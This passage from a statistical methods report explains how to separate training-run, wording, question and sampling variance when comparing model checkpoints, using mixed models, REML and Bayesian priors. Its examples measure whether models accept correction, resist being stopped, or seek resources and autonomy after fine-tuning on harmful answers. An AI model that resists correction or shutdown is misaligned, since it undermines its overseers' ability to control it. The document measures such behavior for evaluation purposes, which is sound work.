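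In Chang and colleagues' study, sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation between two models by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. Three small sizes are too few to show whether the drop at 1 billion is the start of a decline. The evidence for models hundreds of times larger comes from fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein's two fine-tunes of DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the largest open models, differed in misalignment by more than a point on a ten-point scale. Whether pretraining runs vary less at frontier scale is an open question, and anyone who assumes they do should say so.

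### When the successor's recipe differs everywhere

Commercial successors differ from the models they replace in data, size, architecture and post-training, and nobody will train the old model again, so "the same recipe" may seem to have no clear meaning. For example, a run on a fresh sample of web text could count as a repeat of the old recipe or as a new one.

Whether training variance belongs in the error bar depends on which training runs count as interchangeable for the claim. The developer has to decide this, much as they decide which wordings of a question are interchangeable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos varied the initial weights and the order of the data, while the metadata study used different data for each repeat. Both are legitimate ways to rerun a recipe, but they sample from different populations of runs, so developers should report what each rerun kept the same.

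Using the same seed for both recipes doesn't make the runs comparable either. Chang and colleagues repeated one model's pretraining twice on their own hardware, using the original seed and identical starting weights. The new models agreed with the original and with each other barely more than models trained with different seeds did.

The objection does limit what a comparison can explain. If everything changed, the developer can compare the old and new recipes as wholes but can't say which ingredient mattered. If the new recipe only adds a step to the old one, it is better to apply that step to several old checkpoints and compare each checkpoint before and after. Sellam and colleagues did this with training meant to weaken BERT's habit of matching pronouns to stereotyped occupations. Across 25 pretraining runs, the measure of bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before the extra training and from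 0.0 to 0.4 after it. The ranges overlap, so comparing a single model from each group could have shown an increase. In the paired comparison, the measure fell by an average of 0.16, with a *p*-value of 0.001.

They then compared this short treatment with training on the altered text from the beginning, which needed 25 new runs. The full version seemed to reduce bias further, but the *p*-value was 0.132 when both the runs and the 60 test occupations were treated as random. It fell to 0.053 with the runs fixed and to 0.005 with the occupations fixed, so ignoring the variation between occupations would have made the result look clear.

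### Three null comparisons

A noise floor is the spread of differences that appears when nothing of interest has changed. What counts as "of interest" depends on the claim, so the developer needs more than one noise floor. Each is measured with a null comparison, which is designed so that the true difference is zero.

| Null comparison | What varies | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Same checkpoint, resampled | Replies | The two checkpoints differ on these prompts |
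| Same checkpoint, reworded | Replies and wordings | The two checkpoints differ on these questions, however an operator phrases them |
| Same recipe, retrained | Replies and runs | The two recipes differ on these prompts |

Resampling takes the least compute. Kaplan's 40 model configurations each answered the self-interest questions twice, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero in 2 of the 40, as expected by chance. So the error bars are about the right size for sampling noise.

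Even this null can miss a source of variation if both samples come from one session. Kaplan found that readings of the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers. When a company hosts a model, the service around it may change while the weights stay the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) retested a Claude version that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. One component of the model's bias had halved and another was unchanged. The model had also begun to refuse two questions about veterinary cases, and it now reasoned before all of its replies, up from 59%. The developer should therefore test both checkpoints side by side and record the date.

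In a paired comparison, suppose five new wordings of each question lower the old model's acceptance rate from 90% to 88% and the new model's from 86% to 83.5%. Rewording alone shifts the old model by 2 points, but because both models get the same wordings, the noise floor for comparing them is the half-point change in the gap, from 4 to 4.5 points.

Of resampling, rewording the prompts and retraining, only retraining tests whether a difference comes from the training recipe rather than from one particular run of it. Kaplan repeated some fine-tunes with a second seed. With three-quarters of the training answers harmful, the first run scored 1.2 points lower on self-interest than a model fine-tuned only on correct advice, and the second scored 2.3 points lower. With all the answers harmful, the drops were 12.1 and 12.4 points. The large effect clearly appeared in both runs. But two runs that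 agree don't show that training variance is negligible, since two runs will often land close together even when the spread is wide.

For the developer, two samples from the old checkpoint would typically differ by 0.7 points, and two runs of the old recipe by 2.2. If the old recipe's five runs scored between 87% and 91%, as in the earlier example, the new checkpoint's 86% falls just below all of them. But if the recipes were equivalent, the new checkpoint would still be the lowest of the six one time in six. Sellam and colleagues recommend comparing a checkpoint with a set of runs in this way when only one checkpoint exists on one side, but they advise caution because a single checkpoint gives no information about how much results vary between runs of its own recipe.

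### What an audit of released models can conclude

Most public comparisons involve one checkpoint per recipe, because that is all that companies release. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) audited three generations each of four open model series, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They gave all 12 checkpoints the same 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, using three prompt templates and greedy decoding. Test scores changed by an average of 8.0 points from one generation to the next, ignoring direction, and nearly half of the changes were declines. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, went from 42.5% to 51.3% and then to 24.7%.

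Because the average ignores the direction of each change, noise alone would put it above zero. To estimate by how much, Fan and colleagues simulated scores with a constant rate of correct answers for each series, test and template, and got an average change of 2.2 points. The real average was 3.6 times as large. The simulation treats every answer as an independent draw, but the models answered the same questions without sampling, so it may overestimate or underestimate the noise. Fan and colleagues therefore report a ratio and no *p*-value.

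This evidence is good enough for their main conclusion, that a score from one release should not carry over to the next without a new test. That conclusion is about specific checkpoints, so supporting it doesn't require retraining the models. A company that switches from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 will be using the new checkpoint, whether its lower score comes from the training recipe or from an unlucky run. The conclusion is limited, though, because all the models had 12 billion parameters or fewer, four of the five tests were altered versions of the originals, and one template asked for an explanation before the answer, which changes a setting as well as the wording.

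The audit cannot show that the newer recipes produce less truthful models, and Fan and colleagues don't claim that it does. Model size, training data and post-training could all change between generations, and even the five transitions at constant size showed an average change of 7.7 points. To attribute Qwen's fall to its recipe, somebody would have to retrain both generations and find a similar drop.

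## A statistical model that holds all the sources at once

To separate the effect of a training recipe from chance differences between training runs, the developer needs one equation with a separate term for each source of variation. Statisticians call this a mixed model because it has both fixed and random factors. Here the recipe is fixed, while runs, questions, wordings and replies are random.

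### The model, term by term

Let $Y_{arijk}$ be the score of reply $k$ from run $r$ of recipe $a$ to wording $j$ of question $i$. The model is

$$Y_{arijk} = \mu + \alpha_a + u_{r(a)} + q_i + w_{j(i)} + (\alpha q)_{ai} + (\alpha w)_{aj(i)} + \varepsilon_{arijk}$$

Parentheses in a subscript mark nesting, so $w_{j(i)}$ is the effect of wording $j$ within question $i$. Every random term has mean zero and its own variance component.

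| Term | Meaning | Place in the design | In the gap between recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ | Overall mean | – | Cancels |
| $\alpha_a$ | Recipe effect | Fixed | The quantity of interest |
| $u_{r(a)}$ | Luck of the run | Nested in recipe | Stays |
| $q_i$ | Question | Crossed with recipe and run | Cancels |
| $w_{j(i)}$ | Wording | Nested in question, crossed with recipe and run | Cancels |
| $(\alpha q)_{ai}$ | Recipe-by-question interaction | One value per recipe and question | Stays |
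| $(\alpha w)_{aj(i)}$ | Recipe-by-wording interaction | One value per recipe and wording | Stays |
| $\varepsilon_{arijk}$ | Reply noise | Nested in one run and one prompt | Stays |

Suppose the overall acceptance rate is 0.88 and the old recipe adds 0.02. The developer's training run was slightly lucky (+0.01). The question about the half-copied files is hard (−0.10), and the curt wording makes it harder (−0.03). The old recipe does better than the new one on that question (+0.04) but worse with the curt wording (−0.02). These sum to 0.80, so the checkpoint accepts correction in 80% of its replies to that prompt on average. The noise term is the difference between a reply's score and 0.80, which is +0.20 for a reply that accepts (score 1) and −0.80 for one that refuses (score 0).

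Runs are nested in recipes because the first run of the old recipe has nothing in common with the first run of the new one except its number. Wordings are nested in questions for the same reason. Questions and wordings are crossed with recipes and runs, since every checkpoint answers all 200 prompts. In lme4, a widely used package for the R programming language, the model takes one line:

`score ~ recipe + (1|run) + (1|question) + (1|question:wording) + (1|recipe:question) + (1|recipe:question:wording)`

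Each run needs its own label. If the developer labels the first run of each recipe "1", the software treats them as a single run that belongs to both recipes.

Whether wordings are nested within questions also depends on how the developer wrote them. If the five wordings were fixed templates (curt, polite, formal and so on) applied to all 40 questions, a template that suits one recipe would favor it on every question. The study would then have five draws of the wording effect instead of 200, and the error from wording would be far larger.

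Published decompositions often merge terms that this model separates. *From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) splits the variance of multilingual test scores into parts for the choice of languages, the choice of test items and the "seed". It defines the seed part to include randomness from both decoding and fine-tuning. But its question-answering experiment drew five answers to each question from fixed checkpoints, so the seed part there was sampling noise. A reader who took it for training variance would conclude, without evidence, that retraining changes little.

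Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) fitted a simpler version of the developer's statistical model in *Machine individuality*. They asked ten open models to rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant a word is or how closely it relates to morality, with five replies per word. Their equation has a mean, a word effect, a model effect, a model-by-word interaction and noise. The interaction, which they call machine individuality, averaged 16.9% of the variance, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. Because the study used one checkpoint per model and one prompt format per scale, the interaction combines the effects of the training recipe, the training run and the prompt format. The ratings still suggest that models disagree about particular items as well as differing in overall leniency.

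### The variance of the gap

The developer averages each recipe's scores over $R$ runs, $I$ questions, $J$ wordings per question and $K$ replies per run to each prompt, then subtracts one average from the other. Both recipes face the same questions and wordings, so $\mu$, $q$ and $w$ drop out:

$$\bar Y_A - \bar Y_B = (\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\bar u_A - \bar u_B) + (\overline{\alpha q}_A - \overline{\alpha q}_B) + (\overline{\alpha w}_A - \overline{\alpha w}_B) + (\bar\varepsilon_A - \bar\varepsilon_B)$$

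Each bar is an average of independent draws, and the number of draws differs by term. A recipe's average contains $R$ run effects, $I$ question interactions, $IJ$ wording interactions and $RIJK$ reply errors. The variance of an average is the component divided by the number of draws. If the components are the same for both recipes, subtracting doubles each one:

$$\text{Var}(\bar Y_A - \bar Y_B) = 2\left[\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rec}\times q}}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rec}\times w}}{IJ} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}}}{RIJK}\right]$$

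If the recipes differ in how much their runs vary, the developer adds the two recipes' terms separately instead of doubling.

In the running example, the variance components are 0.0009 for runs, 0.006 for recipe-by-question, 0.004 for recipe-by-wording and 0.086 for replies. These are invented, like the rest of the example, but they fit the scores. At acceptance rates of 90% and 86%, the variance of a single 0-or-1 score averages 0.105. The four components add up to 0.097, which leaves about 0.008 for the question and wording effects that both recipes share. The run component corresponds to a standard deviation of 3 points, which is twice the 1.5 points assumed so far and a little below the lower bound of 3.3 for Fraser and colleagues' most variable fine-tune.

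| Source | Component | Number of draws per recipe | Contribution to the variance of the gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 0.0009 | 1 | 0.001800 | 81% |
| Recipe-by-question | 0.006 | 40 | 0.000300 | 13% |
| Recipe-by-wording | 0.004 | 200 | 0.000040 | 2% |
| Replies | 0.086 | 2,000 | 0.000086 | 4% |

If only the replies count, the standard error is the square root of the last contribution, 0.9 points, and the 4-point gap is 4.3 standard errors. Adding the question and wording terms raises the standard error to 2.1 points, so the gap is 1.9 standard errors. Adding the term for runs raises it to 4.7 points, so the gap is only 0.85 standard errors. A 95% interval for the difference between the recipes would then run from about 5 points in the new recipe's favor to 13 points against it.

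The run component is the smallest number in the table but contributes the most to the standard error, because the developer has one draw of it and 2,000 draws of the reply noise. Runs account for under 1% of the variance of a single reply, so reporting only that share would make training variance look negligible. The standard error also depends heavily on the assumed run component of 3 points, and would be 3.0 if that component were 1.5 points.

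If the developer had used five fixed templates and all the variance from wording came from differences between them, that variance would be divided by 5 instead of 200. The standard error, excluding variance between training runs, would rise from 2.1 to 4.5 points.

The model leaves out a plausible interaction between run and question. Chang and colleagues found that models trained alike still fail on somewhat different prompts, so a run probably departs from its general leaning on particular questions. With one run per recipe, this interaction can't be separated from the recipe-by-question term, and the 0.006 already includes it. With several runs, part of that 0.006 would average out, so the formula would overstate the error a little. A developer with several runs can estimate the interaction by adding the term `(1|run:question)`.

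### Estimating the components

The developer has to estimate the variance components from the scores. The oldest method computes mean squares, which measure how far group averages lie from the overall average, sets them equal to the values the model predicts, and solves for the components. Most software now uses a likelihood method. Maximum likelihood finds the components that make the observed scores most probable, but it underestimates variances because it treats fitted averages as the true ones.

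The five runs of the old recipe scored 87%, 88%, 89%, 90% and 91%, and their squared distances from the mean add up to 10. Maximum likelihood divides this by 5, which gives a variance of 2.0. But the mean of 89% came from the same five scores, so they lie closer to it than to the recipe's true mean. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects for this by using only the information that doesn't depend on the fixed effects. In this example, it divides by 4, which gives 2.5. With two runs, the correction doubles the estimate. When every prompt has the same number of replies, REML gives the same estimates as the older method, except that it gives zero where the older method would give a negative variance.

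Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, show why the developer shouldn't just compute averages and compare their spread. They asked five open models to estimate quantities, such as how many bicycles cross a city's main bridge in an hour. Each task had 12 versions that asked about different things (the bridge in the morning, in the evening, at weekends) and ten paraphrases. A model produced the paraphrases by translating the text through two other languages and back into English. They collected 25 replies to every combination. This report calls the versions questions and the paraphrases wordings.

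As with question averages, the spread of the observed wording averages includes leftover reply noise, $\sigma^2_{\text{reply}}/K$, which inflates the wording component. Kunievsky and Evans consider the uncorrected calculation reasonably stable only when most prompts have at least 20 to 30 replies. They therefore fitted a mixed model by REML, which estimates the wording and reply components together. As a check, they refitted it to random subsets with 5, 10, 15 and 20 replies per prompt, and the share of variance due to wording stayed between 0.157 and 0.159. With five replies, the uncorrected calculation would have given about 0.25, because it would have added a fifth of the reply share of 0.46, or 0.09.

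However, stability across reply counts doesn't determine the share's value. In a second check, Kunievsky and Evans compared different assumptions about the shape of the data, and the wording share was about 0.27 under all of them, including the bell curve.

The developer has 10 replies per prompt, which is below that range. The recipe-by-wording component is 0.004, but the uncorrected estimate would be 0.004 + 0.086/10 = 0.0126, about three times as large.

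A mixed model also produces better estimates for individual prompts, through partial pooling. It pulls each prompt's average toward the average of its question, and it pulls hardest on the averages that rest on the fewest replies. The weight on the prompt's own data is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}} + \sigma^2_{\text{reply}}/K}$$

Suppose one checkpoint's wordings have a variance of 0.006 within a question, and the reply variance is 0.086 as before. One wording gets 6 acceptances in 10 replies, while the question as a whole averages 90%. The weight on the wording's own rate is 0.41, and the pooled estimate is 78%. With 60 acceptances in 100 replies, the weight would be 0.87 and the estimate 64%. Pooling helps the developer avoid reading too much into the worst of 200 prompts, some of which will look bad by chance. But if one prompt really does make the model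 resist being stopped, pooling will hide part of the problem until more replies come in. A developer who finds a prompt that looks this bad should sample it again before trusting either the raw or the pooled rate.

A variance can't be negative, so a test of whether a component is zero is at the edge of the possible range, where Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the usual reference distribution for a likelihood test is wrong. Kriegmair and Wulff used simulation instead. For each rating scale, they generated 100 artificial data sets with no model-by-word interaction and fitted the full model to each. The estimated interaction was always below 0.033% of the variance. The developer can apply the same check to the recipe-by-question term.

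Estimating each component also requires the right kind of repetition, whichever software fits the model. With one reply per prompt, the model cannot separate the recipe-by-wording interaction from reply noise. With one wording per question, it cannot separate the recipe-by-question interaction from the recipe-by-wording interaction.

### Yes-or-no scores and rare behavior

The equation above adds effects directly to a probability, which works well enough for comparing average acceptance rates of 86% and 90%. Near 0% or 100%, however, the sum can be an impossible probability, such as an acceptance rate of 104%. The model also treats the reply variance, $p(1-p)$, as constant, although it depends on the acceptance rate.

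The standard remedy is a logit model. It assumes that the number of acceptances in $K$ replies follows a binomial distribution, the distribution of heads in $K$ tosses of a biased coin, and applies the effects to the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value:

$$\text{logit}(p_{arij}) = \mu + \alpha_a + u_{r(a)} + q_i + w_{j(i)} + (\alpha q)_{ai} + (\alpha w)_{aj(i)}$$

The reply term disappears because the binomial distribution supplies that noise.

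The choice of scale affects which interactions appear. A fall in the acceptance rate from 90% to 86% multiplies the odds of acceptance by 0.68. The same factor lowers a 50% rate to 41%, but a 99% rate only to 98.5%. If the new recipe had this effect on every question, the logit model would show no recipe-by-question interaction, while the linear model would show a large one because some questions fell by 9 points and others by half a point.

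The scale also affects the averages. Two questions with acceptance rates of 99% and 60% average 79.5%, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 92.4%. An operator would see the 79.5% rate. Variance components on the logit scale can't go into the variance formula either, so the developer should convert the fitted model's predictions back to probabilities, average those over questions and wordings, and only then take the difference between the two language models.

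These problems are severe when a behavior is rare. If a checkpoint accepts correction in all 2,000 replies, the linear model gives zero uncertainty from replies, as does the simple standard error formula. The logit model has no finite estimate because the log-odds go to infinity. Keeping the estimate finite requires more information, either from other questions and models through pooling or from a prior.

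### Bayesian fitting with HiBayES

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each parameter value is before anyone sees the data, and updates it with the scores to get a posterior distribution. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework and free software for this, built at the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations with nested data and few replies. The software uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws thousands of combinations of parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability. By default it runs four chains, and the user checks that they give similar results before relying on them.

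In one example, Luettgau and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding tests and two reasoning tests. Their statistical model nests tests within domains and domains within systems, and it pools partially between levels. The resulting intervals were consistently wider than plain standard errors.

In another example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items right. The raw average is about 78%, because most of the items test reasoning. The hierarchical model estimated an overall level midway between the two domains' scores. The developer would face the same choice between averages if 30 of the 40 questions were about being stopped and only 10 about retraining. Both averages are valid, but the developer should choose one deliberately.

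Luettgau and colleagues also address scores that cluster at the extremes. They gave four models the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test of tool-using assistants, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model passed every time or failed every time. An ordinary binomial model fits such data poorly. A beta-binomial model fitted better because it gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution that can concentrate near 0 and 1. Answers to questions about correction may follow a similar pattern, with total acceptance on most questions and firm objection on a few.

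One of their recommendations suits the developer less well. They treat two models as different when their 95% intervals don't overlap, and as equivalent when one interval lies wholly inside the other. The first rule misses real gaps, because two independent estimates with equal standard errors must be 2.8 standard errors of the difference apart before their intervals separate. The second can label models equivalent just because data are scarce, since a very wide interval may contain a narrow one whatever the true gap. Using the posterior distribution of the gap itself avoids both problems, and it is easy to compute from the software's posterior draws.

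The example models in *HiBayES* have no level for training runs, because each system is a single checkpoint. Adding that level takes one extra line, $u_{r(a)} \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma_{\text{run}})$, but getting the data to estimate $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is much harder.

### What one, two or three runs can show

With one run per recipe, the data contain only the sum of the recipe effect and the run's random deviation, so they don't identify the training variance. The restricted likelihood is the same for every value of that variance, and a REML program may return an error, a warning or whatever value its search started from.

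Resampling can't estimate training variance from one run per recipe either. Kunievsky and Evans computed their intervals with a bootstrap that follows the nesting, drawing tasks at random, then wordings within tasks, then replies within wordings. A developer could add training runs as another level, but with one run per recipe the bootstrap would draw the same run every time and estimate the training variance as zero.

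Two or three runs give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation between runs. If the averages of $R$ runs are normally distributed, $(R-1)s^2/\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $R-1$ degrees of freedom, where $s$ is the observed standard deviation after removing evaluation noise. For three runs, 95% of that distribution lies between 0.051 and 7.38. The 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is therefore $s\sqrt{2/7.38}$ to $s\sqrt{2/0.051}$, or 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate.

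| Runs per recipe | 95% interval for the training standard deviation, as a multiple of its estimate | Standard errors the gap needs for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No estimate | No test |
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 2.0 |

The last column assumes that both recipes have that many runs and that the developer estimates the standard error from the spread of the run averages. A threshold of 1.96 standard errors is right only if the standard error is known exactly. With two runs of each recipe, the threshold is more than twice that. The test accounts for variation across runs and replies but not across questions, because every run answers the same 40 questions.

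If three runs of the old recipe gave an estimated training standard deviation of 3 points, the interval would run from 1.6 to 19 points. A standard deviation of 1.6 points would be a minor problem, but at 19 points the recipe would produce some models that nearly always accept correction and others that often resist it.

The REML estimate of training variance can also be zero. In the example, this would happen about 4% of the time with three runs, when their results happened to be close together. With one reply per prompt instead of ten, it would happen 28% of the time, because more evaluation noise is subtracted from the observed spread. An estimate of zero from three runs is therefore weak evidence that runs agree. If the developer drops the run term because of it, the error bar again covers only questions, wordings and replies.

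### Priors and pooling across recipes

One remedy is to add a prior based on outside knowledge of how much training runs usually differ. Few people would believe a training standard deviation of 19 points without strong evidence, and the prior builds that doubt into the analysis. A common choice is a half-normal distribution, the right-hand half of a bell curve, whose scale sets how quickly larger values become implausible.

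The effect is easy to calculate for three runs with an estimated standard deviation of 3 points, if evaluation noise is negligible:

| Prior on the training standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| None (the classical interval) | 1.6 to 19 points |
| Half-normal, scale 5 points | 1.7 to 9.2 points |
| Half-normal, scale 2 points | 1.5 to 4.9 points |

The lower end barely changes with the prior, while the upper end depends almost entirely on it. Three runs can rule out a very small training variance but provide little information about a large one. The developer should justify the scale from measured spreads in similar recipes and show the result under more than one prior. A scale of 5 points is defensible given the refusal results from Fraser and colleagues and the Greek fine-tunes, where the standard deviation was 4.4 points. However, both come from small samples, and neither measured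 acceptance of correction.

Default settings need particular scrutiny. Several of the standard deviations in Luettgau and colleagues' examples have half-normal priors with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 0.9 percentage points near 90% acceptance. A developer who copied this prior for training runs would be assuming a 95% chance that the training standard deviation is below 1.8 points, and three runs provide too little data to correct that assumption. The error bar would then leave out most of the training variance.

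Another remedy is to pool recipes. If every recipe has the same training variance, the developer can estimate it by averaging the variances within recipes. Three runs of each of two recipes give four degrees of freedom instead of two, which narrows the interval in the example to between 1.8 and 8.6 points. Ten recipes with two runs each give ten degrees of freedom, as many as eleven runs of a single recipe, and the interval is then 0.70 to 1.8 times the estimate. A developer who tries many variants anyway could learn more about training variance by running each one twice than by running one of them many times.

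Equal variance is a strong assumption, given the sixfold difference in spread between seeds in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. Suppose half of the pooled recipes have a training standard deviation of 1 point and the other half 5 points. The pooled standard deviation would be 3.6 points, so the error bars would be much too wide for the stable recipes and too narrow for the volatile ones, where a false alarm or a missed problem is most likely.

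A hierarchical model can relax the assumption by giving each recipe its own training variance, drawn from a common distribution. This pulls the variance estimates together without making them equal, as partial pooling does with prompt averages. The model needs enough recipes to estimate how much the variances differ, and the recipes have to be alike in the ways that matter. Fine-tunes of a small model for mathematics, for example, are a poor guide to how a large model's attitude to correction varies. Pooling on the log-odds scale also helps when some recipes score near 100%, because the spread in percentage points shrinks there.

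Both remedies, a prior and a pooled variance, assume that the behavior of models trained with the same recipe is normally distributed. If the recipe produces two distinct kinds of model, the remedies only make the estimates for the wrong distribution more precise.

A developer with one run per recipe can still use the formula to calculate how large the training variance would have to be for the gap to lose significance. With 40 questions, 5 wordings and 10 replies, a 10-point gap would stay significant as long as the training standard deviation was below 3.3 points, and readers could judge whether it is likely to be that small. The 4-point gap falls just short of significance even if training adds no variance.

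## Which source is largest on value-relevant measures

The developer's example uses made-up variance components, so its result that training runs cause most of the error depends on the figures chosen. Researchers who have estimated components from real replies disagree about which source is largest.

Kaplan compared versions of two small models on questions about self-interest and found that sampling noise made up 73 to 96% of the variance. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models survey questions about human values and found that changing the tone of the instructions could shift a model's answers by about as much as two countries' answers differ. When Messing studied safety labels, the choice of AI judge mattered most and the wording of the instructions hardly at all. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs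 Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, studied a creative task rather than values and found that the choice of prompt explained nearly as much of the variance in originality as the choice of model.

These answers conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers varied different things:

| Study | Measure | Replies | Wordings | Scorers | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
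| Kaplan | Self-interest, oversight, refusals | 2 per prompt | 6 per question, with no separate component | Same replies scored twice | 2 runs for three recipes, with no component |
| Nguyen and Ahmad | Ten survey questions on values | 10, for one prompt per question | 30 system prompts | One fixed rule | 1 per recipe |
| Messing | Safety labels | One fixed set | 5, of the judge's instructions only | 3 AI judges | None |
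| Haase and colleagues | Originality and number of ideas | 100 per prompt | 10, including personas and strategies | One automated scorer | 1 per recipe |

None of the four studies estimated sampling noise, prompt sensitivity and training variance together. They also measured the noise in a single reply or label, and averaging many replies can reverse the ranking of the sources.

### From one reply to an average

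Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The share of answers that were subtly harmful varied by recipe, from none to all. Kaplan compared each resulting model with the one fine-tuned only on correct answers, so a gap between them shows the effect of the harmful content rather than of fine-tuning itself. The 30 self-interest questions test whether a model declines resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't need. Each question had six wordings, and each checkpoint replied twice to each wording, giving 360 replies per checkpoint.

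Kaplan split the variance of the differences between paired replies into three parts. Scoring the same replies twice gave the variance due to the scorer, and comparing two replies from one checkpoint to the same prompt gave the sampling noise. The remaining 0 to 25% came from questions and wordings that affected one model more than the other.

Those shares are for a single pair of replies, but the developer's error bar is for an average over 360 pairs. Suppose one paired difference has a variance of 100 units. If the pairs were independent, their average would have a variance of 100/360, or 0.28. For the Qwen model trained only on harmful answers and tested without reasoning, replies to the same question were correlated, which multiplied the variance of the average by a design effect of 3.0, to 0.83. Sampling noise made up 73 of the 100 units. Because it is independent from one reply to the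 next, it contributes 73/360, or 0.20, with or without that correlation, which is 24% of 0.83.

Kaplan reports only the shares for one reply. Dividing them by the design effect gives the last column:

| Comparison with the correct-only fine-tune | Gap in points | Sampling noise, share for one reply | Design effect | Sampling noise, share for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% harmful | −1.2 | 84% | 0.9 | 93% |
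| Qwen, reasoning on, 100% harmful | −12.1 | 81% | 1.3 | 62% |
| Llama, 75% harmful | −18.6 | 96% | 1.7 | 56% |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 75% harmful | −30.4 | 82% | 2.4 | 34% |
| Llama, 100% harmful | −30.6 | 84% | 2.7 | 31% |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 100% harmful | −42.9 | 73% | 3.0 | 24% |

The division assumes that the design effect multiplies the variance, not the width of the interval, and Kaplan's other figures fit that assumption. In the last row, the two models gave the aligned answer in 87.8% and 44.8% of replies. If the replies were independent, the standard error of that gap would be 3.1 points. Tripling the variance raises it to 5.4, close to the 5.6 implied by Kaplan's interval.

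Sampling noise is the largest source of variation in a single reply in every row, but it is the largest source for the average only in the top three. Its share falls steadily as the gap grows. Harmful training apparently changed the answers to some questions much more than others, and changed them under every wording of those questions. So when the gap is large, the choice of questions causes most of the error. When the gap is as small as the developer's, sampling noise may still be the main source of error with Kaplan's 12 replies per question, and a smaller one with the developer's 50.

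Kaplan's remainder mixes the effects of questions and wordings, but the design effect contains enough information to attempt a split. Let $e$ be the share of one reply's variance that comes from sampling and scoring, $w$ the share from wordings that affect the two models differently, and $q$ the share from questions that do. In the average, two replies share each prompt and twelve share each question, so with a design effect of $D$

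$$e + w + q = 1, \qquad e + 2w + 12q = D$$

For the last row of the table, $e = 0.75$ and $D = 3.0$, so $w = 0.075$ and $q = 0.175$. Wordings then contribute 2 × 0.075/3.0, or 5%, of the average's variance, and questions contribute 70%. This split is fragile, since the estimated wording share ranges from 2% to about 16% across Qwen's four comparisons and is negative for both of Llama's. Kaplan's data show that questions matter a lot for the average when the gap is large, but not how much wording matters.

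Haase and colleagues collected enough replies to make the same conversion on a different kind of task. They asked 12 models for things to do with a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and 100 replies to each. An automated scorer rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5, and a program counted the ideas. The variance of one reply split as follows:

| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
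| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12% | 11% |
| Sampling noise | 11% | 34% |

In a paired comparison of two models, the shared effect of each prompt cancels, leaving the interaction between model and prompt and the sampling noise. For the number of ideas, sampling noise makes up about three-quarters of the remaining variance when each model gives one reply per prompt, and 3% when each gives 100. Haase and colleagues rightly warn that comparisons based on single replies may mistake sampling noise for real effects, but the 34% doesn't apply to comparisons with many replies.

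Part of the difference between the two measures comes from the scoring. Each reply contained about 48 ideas on average, and its originality score is the mean over those ideas, which averages out much of the randomness within a reply. A yes-or-no label on a reply about self-interest involves no averaging, which helps to explain why Kaplan's sampling share is so much higher.

### Close wordings and distant ones

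Nguyen and Ahmad used ten questions from the Integrated Values Survey, a merger of two international surveys. One question is how justifiable abortion is, on a scale from 1 to 10. Political scientists combine a country's ten average answers into a position on a map with one axis from traditional to secular values and another from survival to self-expression. Nguyen and Ahmad placed 10 of their 12 models on the same map. The other two refused to answer some questions.

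They put each question under 30 system prompts, combining three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". To measure sampling noise, they collected ten replies under one of those prompts. For each model and question, they then divided the combined noise by the spread between models:

$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{sampling}} + \sigma_{\text{wording}}}{\sigma_{\text{between models}}}$$

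Each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. The ratio could be computed for 117 model-question pairs. It exceeded 1 in 49 of them, and its median was 0.87.

Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that their formula overstates the noise, because it adds the standard deviations of independent sources when it should add their variances. If the numerator is instead the square root of the summed variances, their published components give a ratio above 1 for about 37 pairs, or 32%. The ratio also compares the noise in one reply with the spread between model averages. On the abortion question, Gemma2-2B had a sampling standard deviation of 1.66 scale points and a wording standard deviation of 0.90, against a spread of 1.46 between models, which gives a ratio of 1.76. The average of ten replies to each of 30 interchangeable wordings would have a standard error of only 0.19 points, or 0.13 of the spread. The 49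 pairs are therefore a good reason not to judge a model by one reply, but a weaker reason to distrust a test that averages many replies and wordings.

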